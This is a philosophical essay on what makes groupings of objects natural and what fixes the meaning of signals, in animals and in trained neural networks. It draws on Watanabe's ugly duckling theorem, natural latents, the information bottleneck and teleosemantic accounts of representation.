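Take a cygnet and two ducklings, A and B. A predicate is a description, such as "has grey feathers", that is either true or false of each bird. If we count two predicates as one when they are true of the same birds, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible predicates.

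| Birds the predicate is true of | Cygnet and A | Cygnet and B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | |
| Cygnet only | | | |
| A only | | | |
| B only | | | |
| Cygnet and A | Shared | | |
| Cygnet and B | | Shared | |
| A and B | | | Shared |
| All three | Shared | Shared | Shared |

Every pair of birds shares exactly two predicates, and each bird in a pair also satisfies two that the other doesn't. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson measures similarity by dividing the number of shared predicates by the number that are true of at least one of the pair. Every pair then scores 2/6, or one third, so the cygnet is as similar to each duckling as the ducklings are to each other.

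The same result holds for any number of objects, n. A predicate that two objects share is true of both, and can be true or false of each of the other n − 2. Any two objects therefore share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

Which predicates seem artificial depends on the ones we start with, and this applies even to predicates most people would want to throw out, such as "is the cygnet or duckling A". Suppose that four cards show a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and let "zim" mean "red circle or blue square". Someone whose basic words were "zim" and "circle" would have to define "red" as "zim circle or non-zim square", which sounds just as artificial as our definition of "zim". The red circle is least like the blue square if we compare the cards by colour and shape, but least like the red square if we compare them by shape and zimness. If we use all three properties, every pair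 of cards agrees in exactly one.

Nelson Goodman's word "grue" is a similar example. It applies to things examined before a certain date and found to be green, and to all other things if they are blue. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of the same kind of relativity. Titelbaum, in *Not Enough There There*, argues that this dependence on language is a problem for any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence.

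Some philosophers reply that only certain predicates stand for real properties. David Armstrong held that if "red" and "square" stand for properties, then "red and square" does too, at least if something is both, but "red or square" doesn't. Blumson argues, following John Bacon, that this leaves each thing with only one property. Suppose a card is red and square, and both are properties. Then "red and square" is also a property. But "red" is equivalent to "red, or both red and square", which joins two properties with "or". Armstrong's rule forbids this unless the two are the same property. So being red is the same as being red and square, and by the same reasoning being square is too. If each thing has only one property, things that differ have none in common, and every pair is again equally alike.

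Blumson's own solution is to give predicates different weights. Suppose the predicate that is true only of A and B, "is a duckling", has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1. The ducklings' similarity rises to 4/8, while the cygnet's similarity to either duckling falls to 2/8. But if we gave the extra weight to a predicate that is true only of the cygnet and A, such as "hatched on a Tuesday", those two would be the most alike.

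Logic can restrict the weights a little. Blumson thinks "red and square" should count for at least as much as "red", and "red" for at least as much as "red or square". But he also thinks "red or orange" should count for more than "yellow or purple", because red things are similar in colour to orange things. So we need to know something about similarity before we can choose the weights.

Goodman thought the weights given to properties depend on what people consider important. David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others. Watanabe's theorem is compatible with both views, because it shows only that counting shared predicates isn't enough to make one grouping better than another. The weights could still come from the world rather than from anyone's purpose.

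### Choosing what to keep

Engineers who compress data have to make a similar choice. A transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits than a recording and is enough for someone who wants the words, but it is much less useful for identifying the speaker by voice. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that the standard theory of compression requires engineers to specify how bad each kind of loss would be. If they specify this arbitrarily, their choice of which features are important is arbitrary too.

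Tishby and colleagues' method instead requires a second variable, Y, which stands for what matters. If X is the original item and T is the code or group that we assign to it, the best code is the one that minimises

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

where I is mutual information. I(X;T) is the number of bits that the code keeps about the item, which is its cost. I(T;Y) is the number of bits it keeps about what matters, and β is how much each of those bits is worth.

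Suppose the four cards are equally likely, so it takes two bits to identify one. We can keep one bit by recording the card's colour, its shape or whether it is zim. The table gives the scores when β is 2, and lower scores are better.

| What the code records | Bits kept about the card | Score if colour matters | Score if shape matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | −1 | 1 |
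| Shape | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Zim or not | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour and shape | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The three codes each use one bit, and only the choice of Y makes one of them better. If we try to avoid choosing by letting Y be the card itself, so that every detail matters, all three score −1 and keeping both bits scores −2, which leaves no reason to group the cards.

However, Y needn't be anybody's goal. It could be the future of the signal that X comes from. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) explains how the method is related to Crutchfield's predictive states. The cards are also an unusual case, because we can't guess a card's shape from its colour. In most of the world, we can guess some of a thing's features from others. If we see that a bird has webbed feet, for example, we can guess that it swims.

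### Patterns that any observer could find

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from the fact that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. So few examples can't rule out every other grouping the word might stand for. Babies must therefore favour some groupings before they hear the word, and these must be roughly the ones that adults favour. Wentworth and Lorell look for a mathematical reason why different minds might agree in this way.

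Suppose that Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. She doesn't know the coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads. The bias is a latent variable, which is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation means that the parts of the data are independent once we know the variable. If Carol gets 700 heads in the first batch, she should expect about 700 in the second. But if she already knows that the bias is 0.7, the first batch tells her nothing more about the second.
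- Redundancy means that we can work out the variable from each part alone. Carol can estimate the bias from either batch, usually to within about 0.03.

The bias therefore meets the redundancy condition only approximately, but many other variables fail it badly. Carol can't use the second batch to work out how the seventeenth flip landed. A record of all 2,000 flips would satisfy mediation, because nothing would be left to predict, but she can't work out the whole record from one batch.

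Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about two variables, M and R. If the parts are independent once we know M, and we can work out R from each part alone, then M determines R. To see why, suppose we know M but are still unsure about R. We could then learn R by looking at one part, and so learn something new about the other part. But that is impossible if the parts are independent once we know M, so M must already determine R.

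The theorem also holds approximately. Let R be whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Carol can usually guess R from the second batch. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, her remaining uncertainty about R averages 0.058 bits, mostly because the coin might be almost fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines R to within about 0.12 bits.

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two batches, but explain them with different latent variables, each of which makes the batches independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, she can work it out from each batch, so the main theorem applies. If it isn't, Bob's variable might not determine it. For example, his variable could be the first batch or the second, since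 either one makes the batches independent.

If both variables are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how Alice and Bob label them. Alice might think in probabilities and Bob in betting odds. This is a reason to prefer the bias to other summaries of the flips, and it doesn't depend on what Alice or Bob wants.

### What Alice and Bob must already share

Natural latents don't always exist. If we treat a card's colour and shape as its two parts, the parts share no information, and the only natural latent is one that never varies. Suppose instead that the two colours are equally common, and that 90% of red cards show circles and 90% of blue cards show squares. Someone who saw only the shape would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the colour, out of a possible 1 bit, so colour is far from being a natural latent, even though the correlation is useful.

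Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which predictions that are close by a standard measure lead to very different latents. A channel carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that its output copies its input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions are so only about 50 bits apart, yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty. One reader replied that Alice and Bob have very different views of the world, and that people with slightly different experiences wouldn't normally disagree like this. This seems right, because 50 bits of evidence is enough to turn near-certainty into near-certainty of the opposite.

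A more important assumption is that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same parts. *Interoperable High Level Structures* describes how the natural latent depends on the choice of parts. If the parts are pieces of one tree, the tree's genome is a natural latent, because we could sequence it from any piece. If the parts are different mai tais, the natural latent is whatever mai tais have in common, such as their chemical composition. The available parts also depend on an observer's senses. Many small patches of a sighted person's visual field turn red when she looks at a red car, but redness is less likely to stand out for someone who has been blind from birth.

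Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation makes a similar assumption. As *Elementary condensation* explains it, any two agents who divide up some data well enough will agree on which concepts it contains. But according to *Condensation and relevance*, both this theory and natural latents require the agents to agree in advance on a few "given variables", such as the readings of scientific instruments.

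### Compression as a standard

We can also judge a pattern by how much it shortens a description of the data. Description length was used earlier to test whether a system has a purpose, but it can also test for patterns that have nothing to do with purposes. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) considers a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces bars. A computer has then changed some of the dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. In Dennett's view, the picture contains a real pattern if a shorter description exists, even if nobody ever finds it.

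Suppose describing the bars takes 50 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of corrections takes about 73 more bits, so the full description takes about 120. If 25% are wrong, the full description takes about 780 bits, which is still a saving. If half are wrong, the corrections alone take about 900 bits, and no pattern remains.

This standard excludes many of the groupings in Watanabe's theorem. Shalizi and Crutchfield quote Jorge Luis Borges on an encyclopedia that divides animals into groups such as those that belong to the Emperor, stray dogs, those that have just broken a flower vase, and those that resemble flies from a distance. They object that we learn nothing about animals from this scheme. If we know that an animal is a duck, we can infer that it has feathers and webbed feet, but if we know only that it has just broken a vase, we can infer almost nothing else about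 it.

The length of a description depends on the language, so words like "zim" might seem to cause trouble again. But someone who has no word for "red" can define one and then use it as often as she likes. The cost of the definition could decide which description of four cards is shorter, but it would hardly matter for a million cards. (A more practical difficulty is that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every set of data.)

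Compression doesn't always pick out a single pattern, though. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on what comes next in some data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works harder on each bet. Both get rich, so Dennett thinks both patterns are real. Which one to use depends on how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort the observer can put in.

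He thinks the same could be true of two interpretations of a person, Ella. One might correctly predict that she will attempt suicide, while the other fails to predict this but better predicts what she orders in restaurants. A friend would have an excellent reason to prefer the first interpretation, even if both compressed Ella's behaviour equally well.

### Do the two cases conflict?

Watanabe's theorem applies to Carol's coin too. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible records of her flips, and any two different records share the same number of possible predicates. By this count, a record with 1,400 heads is no more similar to another with 1,400 heads than to one with 600. Yet the coin's bias comes close to meeting Wentworth and Lorell's conditions.

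These results are compatible because Watanabe's theorem gives every predicate the same weight and doesn't use probabilities, which natural latents depend on. The same coin produced both batches, so each batch contains information about the other. Even if nobody cares about the coin, this gives us a reason to pay more attention to the number of heads than to most other features of the record.

The information bottleneck can give the same result. Let X be the first batch and Y the second. The smallest code for X that keeps all its information about Y records only the number of heads in X, which takes about ten bits, and ignores their order. Y is another part of the world, not a purpose, so one grouping can be better than another even when no purpose is given.

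The thermostat is similar. Suppose two thermometers hang on opposite walls of a room. When the boiler warms the room, both readings rise, and someone who knew the room's temperature would learn little more about one reading from the other. The room's temperature is therefore close to being a natural latent, whether or not anybody wants a warm room. A match held near one thermometer isn't close to being one, because the other doesn't respond to it. With only one thermometer, we would have to divide the readings in some other way, such as by time of day, and a different pattern might stand out. Someone worried about fire would care more about the match, however many thermometers there were.

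## Does finding a useful pattern already settle what its signal means?

A small animal might have a brain cell that fires when the grass rustles and makes the animal run. Loud rustles go with predators more often than faint ones do, and they would even if no animal cared. Detecting this pattern seems separate from having a signal that means "predator", but two things can be separate in several ways.

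A child usually learns the tune and the words of a song together. We can still define the tune without mentioning the words, and the tune doesn't settle what the words are, since people can sing other words to it. We can ask the same three questions about patterns and meanings:

- **Definition.** Can we say what the pattern is without mentioning a purpose, and what the meaning is without mentioning how anyone found the pattern?
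- **Order of learning.** Does a system find patterns first and give them meanings afterwards?
- **What makes the meaning so.** Once we know which pattern a signal tracks, could its meaning still be different?

### From information to use

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four things that scientists look for when they say that a brain or a neural network represents something. A signal may carry information, that information may be useful, its format may be usable, and the system may use it, but each of these can be true without the next.

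Signals in a rat's brain may carry information about the texture of a maze's walls. That information is useless to a rat looking for the way through, but it becomes useful if the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. So anyone who calls a pattern useful has already assumed some task.

The signals that leave the eye carry useful information about which object is in view, but not in a usable format, because the brain still has to do a lot of processing to extract it. Researchers often test the format by checking whether a weighted sum of the signals is enough to give the answer. The cards from earlier, which were "zim" if they had a red circle or a blue square, show how informative signals can fail this test. If food lies under the zim cards, and an animal has one cell that responds to red and another that responds to circles, the two cells together carry all the information it needs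 to find the food. But zim cards activate both cells or neither, and no weighted sum can separate them from the cards that activate only one.

A system can also carry information that it could use but doesn't. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is moving, many of its cells may carry information about direction. If experimenters alter the activity of a brain area called MT, the monkey's judgements change. Other cells might carry the same information in an equally usable form without affecting the monkey's decision.

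Even when an animal uses a signal, people can still disagree about what it means, as they do about the frog's signal. Someone wearing goggles that swap left and right reaches to the wrong side of a cup, although the signals from their eyes carry as much information as before. We can call this an error only if we say what the reaching is for.

### Patterns first, words later

Children's ability to learn words from few examples, which interested Wentworth and Lorell, is the clearest case for separate stages. Suppose things differ in 20 yes-or-no features, and a child could attach a word to any grouping of them. There would be about a million kinds of thing, and 2 to the power of a million ways to group them. Each time somebody says whether a thing is a teacup, the child gains at most one bit, so she would need about a million examples to learn the word. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of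 Semantics* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a word only has to label one of a small number of groups that the child has already found.

They tried this on a well-known set of measurements of about 150 irises, running a clustering program twice from different starting points without giving it the flowers' names. Each run's group labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. The two runs had found nearly the same groups, so one named flower from each group would be almost enough to teach the names.

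However, somebody chose the four measurements the program received: the length and width of the petals and sepals. A florist might have recorded colour and price instead. Wentworth and Lorell admit that they haven't explained where such features come from, so somebody's purpose may have shaped the data before the clustering began.

One reader of the essay agreed that there are two stages, and that the brain first builds a model to predict what it will see and hear. A child can have the concept of a teddy bear before anybody names one. But the reader doubted that we can describe every part of this model without describing human beings. "Contaminate", for example, implies someone with preferences. Sugar contaminates petrol but not tea, and chemistry alone wouldn't explain why. So the two-stage picture is more plausible for irises and teddy bears than for contaminated things.

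*The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (Li and Zhang, 2025) describes a machine that has purposes from the start. The paper aims to explain consciousness, but its account of learning doesn't depend on that. The machine sits in a closed room, learns about the world only through an array of lights, and acts by pressing buttons. A few of the lights are good or bad for it from the beginning, much as reward signals are for an animal, and the rest have no value yet.

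Two of Li and Zhang's principles matter here:

- **The Prediction Principle.** The machine looks for rules such as "if these lights are on and I press this button, those lights will come on". When it finds one, it treats whatever causes each group of lights as an object. For example, it could form the concept of a football because the way a football looks predicts how it feels, and the reverse.
- **The Priority Principle.** The machine gives priority to rules that bear on the good and bad lights. Lights that lead to a good light become worth having too, like the sound that came before the mouse's cheese, so the machine's network of rules grows outwards from the built-in lights.

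The Prediction Principle doesn't involve good or bad, and a machine for which nothing was good or bad could still discover footballs. So patterns and purposes are defined separately. But the Priority Principle combines them in learning, and a real machine would need something like it, because even 100 lights have about 10³⁰ possible groups, far too many to check. Two machines with the same lights could end up with different lists of objects if different lights were good for them, and every object on both lists could correspond to a real pattern.

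### Is prediction already a purpose?

A standard Bayesian model starts with a fixed list of variables, and learning only changes the probabilities of their values. In the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, Kumar worries that real minds don't learn in such separate stages, but create variables while they update their beliefs. Perhaps our small animal once treated all rustles alike, and began to treat loud ones differently after some narrow escapes. We could say that it changed its beliefs about rustles or that it gained a new variable, loudness, and it is hard to see why either description would be better. Kumar is probably right, but his worry concerns only the order of learning. A pattern and its meaning could still be different things even if the animal learned both at once.

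Demski's *Teleosemantics!* (2023) defines meaning by a kind of pattern-finding, in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. On this account, a map is about a city, and not the reverse, because mapmakers change the map to fit the city. Mutual information can't explain this difference, since it is the same in both directions. If Demski is right, a process that improves a system's predictions already has a purpose, which is accuracy, and the system's signals could have meanings before anyone attached words or values to them.

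Finding a useful pattern gives a system's signals a standard of correctness, but it doesn't always settle what they are about. Suppose a program adjusts one of its variables until it predicts the readings of two thermometers well. The adjustments made the variable fit both the readings and the temperature of the room. We still have to decide which of the two it is supposed to be accurate about.

A person who says "your hair is a mess" may have chosen those words because they fit the hair, even if the listener takes them as an insult. Demski acknowledges that a speaker who chose every word for its effect might never aim at accuracy, and the words would then have no meaning on his account. He replies that accuracy can be a reliable subgoal for someone who ultimately wants something else.

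A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I*, a dialogue about what the signals inside neural networks represent, would use predictions alone to decide what a signal means. Suppose a neuron that usually fires for horses fires when someone sees a cow at night. If she confidently expects to see a horse when she switches on a torch, she has made a mistake. If she expects either a brown coat or black and white patches, the neuron may just mean "horse or cow at night". This is an attractive answer to the disjunction problem. It also allows people to be wrong about stars and comets, and the commenter doubts that evolution can explain such errors. Li and Zhang similarly say that seeing a red apple is accurate if later tests, such as touching it, turn out as expected, and inaccurate if the object turns out to be a red lamp.

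Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, also looks to the future to explain meaning, because he thinks theories based on an agent's history struggle to give its signals definite meanings while still allowing that they can be wrong. But predictions can only help settle a signal's meaning if the signal leads to predictions. The small animal's cell makes it run, though the animal may expect nothing in particular.

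### What does the rustle signal mean?

Suppose that failing to run from a predator costs the animal 100 units and running for no reason costs 1. If the chance of a predator is p, staying costs 100p on average and running costs 1 − p. Running is better when

1 − p < 100p, or p > 1/101

which is about 1%. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, concludes from a similar example, with a threshold of 1 in 100, that 99% of an animal's flights will be false alarms and that this is perfectly normal. Strictly, that is true only of noises right at the threshold, since other noises will be better evidence of a lion.

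Here is what the animal might hear in 10,000 rustles.

| Rustle | Number | Predators | Chance of a predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Loud | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The best cell would fire for medium and loud rustles. The animal would then run 972 times for nothing and miss nine predators, for a total loss of 1,872. The loss would be 2,790 if it ran only from loud rustles, 3,700 if it never ran, and 9,963 if it always ran. A predator is there only 28 of the 1,000 times the cell fires, so the signal is false 97.2% of the time if it means "predator" but always true if it means "there is at least a 1% chance of a predator".

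Many defenders of teleosemantics would choose "predator", just as Papineau holds that the vervet monkeys' call means "eagle" even if nearly every call is a false alarm. Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, takes the same view of cockroaches. A cockroach has fine hairs at its rear that respond to moving air. When a gust is fast enough, certain neurons fire and the cockroach takes evasive action. Artiga thinks this firing means something like "there is a predator around" and is probably false most of the time.

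Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, offer a way to calculate this. They distinguish two kinds of meaning. A signal's informational content is the probability of each state of the world, given the signal, which for our cell is 2.8% for a predator and 97.2% for none. Its functional content depends on which states help to keep the signal in use. A state counts only if the response to the signal does better in that state than the best policy without signals does on average. Without the cell, the animal's best policy would be never to run, which gives an average loss of 0.37 per rustle. In this example, the animal loses nothing by running from a predator, which is better than that average, but loses 1 by running from the wind, which is worse. Only predators count, so the functional content is "predator", however rare predators are.

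Demski's definition seems to favour the other answer. If selection had optimised the cell for accuracy about predators, the best cell would never fire, because it would be wrong only 37 times in 10,000. The actual cell is wrong 981 times, but it is always right about whether the chance of a predator is at least 1%. Missing a predator should count for more than a false alarm, but that is because the animal might die, not because a miss is less accurate.

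Björnsson, in *Strategic content*, thinks that signals like a beaver's splash have two meanings. When a beaver senses danger it splashes, and other beavers dive. Diving saves a beaver only if there is a predator, so the splash means that predators are here now. But selection also favoured beavers that struck a good balance between diving too often and not often enough. Diving fits that strategy only if the risk is high enough, so the splash also means that there is a significant risk of predators, which can be true even when no predator is there.

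Björnsson's second meaning is hard to avoid when an animal has more than two options. He imagines a thirsty gazelle near a waterhole where there may be lions.

| Approach | Value if lions are there | Value if not | Best when the chance of lions is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the water | −20 | 10 | 5% |
| Cautious | −2 | 8 | 25% |
| Very cautious | −1 | 6 | 75% |
| Stay away | 0 | 0 | 95% |

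(The last column covers only the four probabilities he considers.) The signals behind the two cautious approaches represent different probabilities that lions are present. We can't explain the difference by saying that one signal means "lions" and the other means "no lions", because both approaches get the gazelle to water if there are no lions and let it escape if there are.

Millikan denies that claims about likelihood are true or false in this way, because no one group of cases is the right one for measuring the likelihood. For example, predators might cause 3.5% of medium rustles at dusk but only 0.5% of those at noon. If the cell fires for a medium rustle at noon, the chance of a predator is at least 1% if we count all medium rustles, but not if we count only those at noon. Björnsson replies that the right group is whichever one explains why selection kept the strategy. For a cell that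 can't distinguish noon from dusk, that is presumably all medium rustles. This is a reasonable answer, although selection may not always pick out one group.

I see no reason to choose between the two meanings of the small animal's signal. "Predator" explains why running sometimes saves its life, and "at least a 1% chance of a predator" explains why it so often runs when there is no predator.

Both meanings depend on more than the pattern in the rustles. If the penalty for missing a predator were only 20 units, the threshold would rise to 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the best cell would fire only for loud rustles. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* presents a model of prey, with the example of a jellyfish responding to ambiguous touches, that separates how well an animal can tell cues apart from how readily it flees from a given cue. Telling cues apart is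 close to pure pattern-finding, while readiness to flee depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. But better senses also use energy, so whether they evolve depends on how much they benefit the animal.

### The same detector in a hunter's hands

Suppose a deer hunter has a device that buzzes for exactly the rustles that make the cell fire. Deer cause 300 of the 1,000 medium and loud rustles, predators cause 28 and the wind causes the rest. The buzz and the cell's firing carry the same information about deer and predators. But when a deer sets off both, the animal with the cell runs for no reason, while the hunter has found what he wanted. If the cell's signal means "predator" and the buzz means "deer", then the cell's signal is false and the buzz is true.

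So the pattern alone doesn't determine what the signal means. The example doesn't depend on the hunter's intentions. If a leopard had evolved the same cell to find deer, Millikan could say that its signal meant "prey", even though it fired for the same sounds as the small animal's. Someone who looked only at what causes the signal would find no difference between the two animals, and so would have no reason to call the deer a false alarm for the small animal and a success for the leopard.

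Something similar happens when one species listens to another's alarm calls. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* models a caller whose own costs and benefits determine when it calls. A listener with different predators could therefore flee from a call that was correct for the caller but irrelevant to the listener. Baker and colleagues give the example of a baby whose internal state of distress may represent only its own discomfort. Once the baby has a parent who responds to its crying, the same state also represents a need for help.

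But the hunter may want to change the device, depending on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that deer cause 25% of medium rustles and 75% of loud ones. If missing a deer is ten times as bad as stalking nothing, he should investigate whenever the chance of a deer is above 1/11, or about 9%, and the device suits him well. If the two mistakes are equally bad, he should investigate only when a deer is more likely than not. He would then reset the device to buzz only for loud rustles, even though the relation between loudness and deer had not changed.

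## What fixes the meaning of signals inside a trained neural network?

The hunter can decide which rustles make his device buzz, but nobody decides what triggers most of the signals inside a trained neural network. Engineers choose the architecture (how many units the network has and how they connect), the training data, and the loss, which measures how bad the network's outputs are. The weights, which determine how strongly one unit affects another, start at random values, and gradient descent changes them little by little to reduce the loss.

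In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank that uses a network with about 150,000 connections to calculate credit scores. The network gives a customer called Lucie a score of 550, and the bank refuses her a loan. The bank can tell her what the 550 means, because it trained the network to match scores that human assessors had given. Lucie then points to a unit in the middle of the network, whose output starts with 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. The engineers had no intentions about the number and gave it no label, so any meaning it has must come from something else.

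### Is training a kind of selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the meaning of a network's internal signals could come from training. Training keeps arrangements of weights that reduce the loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals reproduce, so the function of an arrangement is what it does to reduce the loss. The main difference they see is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. They don't think this matters, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

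The lack of competitors seems a bigger difference. Take a network with a single weight, w, which predicts a number y by multiplying an input x by w. Its loss is (wx − y)². Suppose that x is 1, y is 3 and w starts at 1, so the loss is 4. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss,

2x(wx − y) = −4

and moves w a small fraction of that amount in the opposite direction. If the fraction is a tenth, w becomes 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. Networks with weights of 0.6 and 1.4 never competed. There was only one network, and the slope showed which way to change it.

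Taken literally, Neander's definition of function doesn't apply to the network, because the network has no genes and no ancestors. Nor does any other definition that requires copying. Garson and Papineau don't require copying, but they require something to persist while its rivals disappear, and a weight of 0.6 was never a rival because it never existed. Shea's account still applies, since it requires only that learning has stabilised an outcome.

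Garson and Papineau's definition may still apply to larger parts of a network. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had a general method that worked on new examples too, and training then removed the memorised answers. Two mechanisms had existed in one network and only one survived, much as one of the rat's two synapses did. (Both gave the right answers on the training examples, so accuracy alone can't explain which survived. Engineers often penalise large weights as well, which would favour the more economical mechanism.)

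Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also think that training can supply functions, and they accept what this implies about networks without a past. They imagine "Swamp LLM", a large language model (a network for predicting text) whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. In their view its states mean nothing, because no process selected them, though even brief further training would start to give them functions. They add that the states would at first carry no information about the world. But as soon as someone gave Swamp LLM some text, its states would vary with the text exactly as the trained model's do. It would lack only the history. (A copy of a trained model on somebody else's computer isn't a Swamp LLM, because training explains why its weights have the values they do.)

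### Predicting text or tracking the world?

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Gradient descent then raises the probability of the token that actually came next, which might be "mat" after "The cat sat on the". This process does not check whether the text describes a real cat.

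In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't connect words to things. They imagined two castaways on separate islands who send each other messages over a telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to answer them itself. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the castaways.

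Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people have had no contact with enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they have learned about it from others. On their view, a language model can do the same by learning from what people have written. If this is right, the model's states have derived meaning, because their meaning comes partly from what the writers meant. But that meaning could still be intrinsic, like the meaning of the thermostat's signal in the abandoned house, because it wouldn't depend on anyone interpreting the states.

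A causal chain doesn't provide a standard of correctness, though. A state can be right or wrong about uranium only if it has the function of tracking uranium, and not just the word "uranium". Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pre-training can sometimes supply such functions, because there are far more descriptions than situations. If there were 1,000 situations and 10,000 ways to describe each, a model would need ten million entries to memorise every description. If it could identify which situation a text was about, it would need to keep track of only 1,000 situations, plus some rules for putting them into words.

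Goldstein and Levinstein likewise say that representing the world could be a means to predicting the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead treat prediction as the means. They call it the model's "proximate" function and say that one possible "ultimate" function it serves is describing the world accurately.

The order matters when the text is wrong. Suppose "The capital of Australia is" appears often in the training data, followed by "Sydney" 80% of the time and "Canberra" the other 20%. A model that gives these words probabilities of 80% and 20% has an average loss of 0.72 bits, while a model that reverses the two, favouring the truth, has an average loss of 1.92 bits. Pre-training therefore favours matching the text wherever text and truth conflict, so Goldstein and Levinstein have the order right for this stage. A state could still have the function of tracking the real capital,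 because a good model might predict the text by tracking both the capital and how often writers get it wrong. Similarly, a heart has the function of pumping blood even though it does so to circulate oxygen.

### Does later training change the function?

Developers usually fine-tune a language model, which means training it further after pre-training. In one common method, people rank the model's answers by standards such as honesty and helpfulness, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is that if raters reward true answers, this training gives some of the model's states the function of tracking facts. The model could still often be wrong, as the vervet monkeys' calls often are.

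But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, fine-tuning will favour "Sydney". So the function seems closer to tracking what the raters would approve of, which matches the truth only as far as they are well informed. Training a robot to pick up cups would be different if the reward depended on what happened to the cup, because dropping it would count as a failure whatever anyone believed. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that such training could add to a model's connections with the world. But they point out that putting a language model in a robot adds no such connections if the results of the robot's actions never affect the model's weights. On this view, adding a camera and limbs wouldn't be enough to answer Searle.

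Cappelen and Dever give an example in which retraining changes what an output means. A bank trains a network to flag loans that borrowers won't repay, and later retrains it to minimise the bank's losses from its decisions. Suppose a $1,000 loan has a 60% chance of default and a $500,000 loan has a 10% chance. The original network flags only the small loan, and the retrained one flags only the large loan. The small loan then defaults and the large one is repaid. If a flag still means "this borrower will default", the retrained network was wrong about both. If it now means "this will be a costly default", as Cappelen and Dever suggest, the network was wrong only about the large loan. If it means "this loan is too risky", the network may have made no mistake.

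Cappelen and Dever then suppose that the bank trains the network on the bank's overall financial health. We could say that the network now detects loans that would be good for the bank. But if a human adviser said he looked for loans that would be good for the bank, we would think he was hiding something. He must look for some property, P, because loans with P are good for the bank. The network must also respond to some such property, and possibly nobody knows what it is. This is the same dispute as the one about the frog, with P in place of "small, dark and moving" and the bank's health in place of food. Cappelen and Dever don't decide whose purpose matters. It could be the designers' purpose, the system's own, which would require some equivalent of survival, or that of the people and the machine together.

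### Does this explanation assume what it should explain?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that theories based on functions don't explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu accepts that training produces "statistical encodings", states that compress regularities in the data. For the richer kind of representation Wu wants to explain, a state must stand for something, the system's use of it must be sensitive to what it stands for, and the system's own organisation must be able to register a mismatch as a failure.

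Wu grants that natural selection doesn't presuppose meaning, but objects that teleosemantics applies only to a state that something already uses as a guide, and doesn't explain how anything first came to use a state this way. Explaining that by an earlier case would only raise the question again.

The signalling game suggests that a consumer needn't use a signal as a representation before selection or learning starts to give it meaning. At the start, a signal only determines which urn the Receiver draws from, and the draw is random. The signal has a causal effect, but it would be strange to say that the Receiver is using its meaning, because it has none yet. After enough wins, the players have a code.

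Wu could answer that the code still isn't the richer kind of representation, because a failure must register within the system and not just with an observer. A language model whose weights no longer change might well fail this test. But the test would be demanding for animals too. Sperry's frogs went on missing flies without correcting their aim, yet most defenders of teleosemantics would still say the frogs' signals were false.

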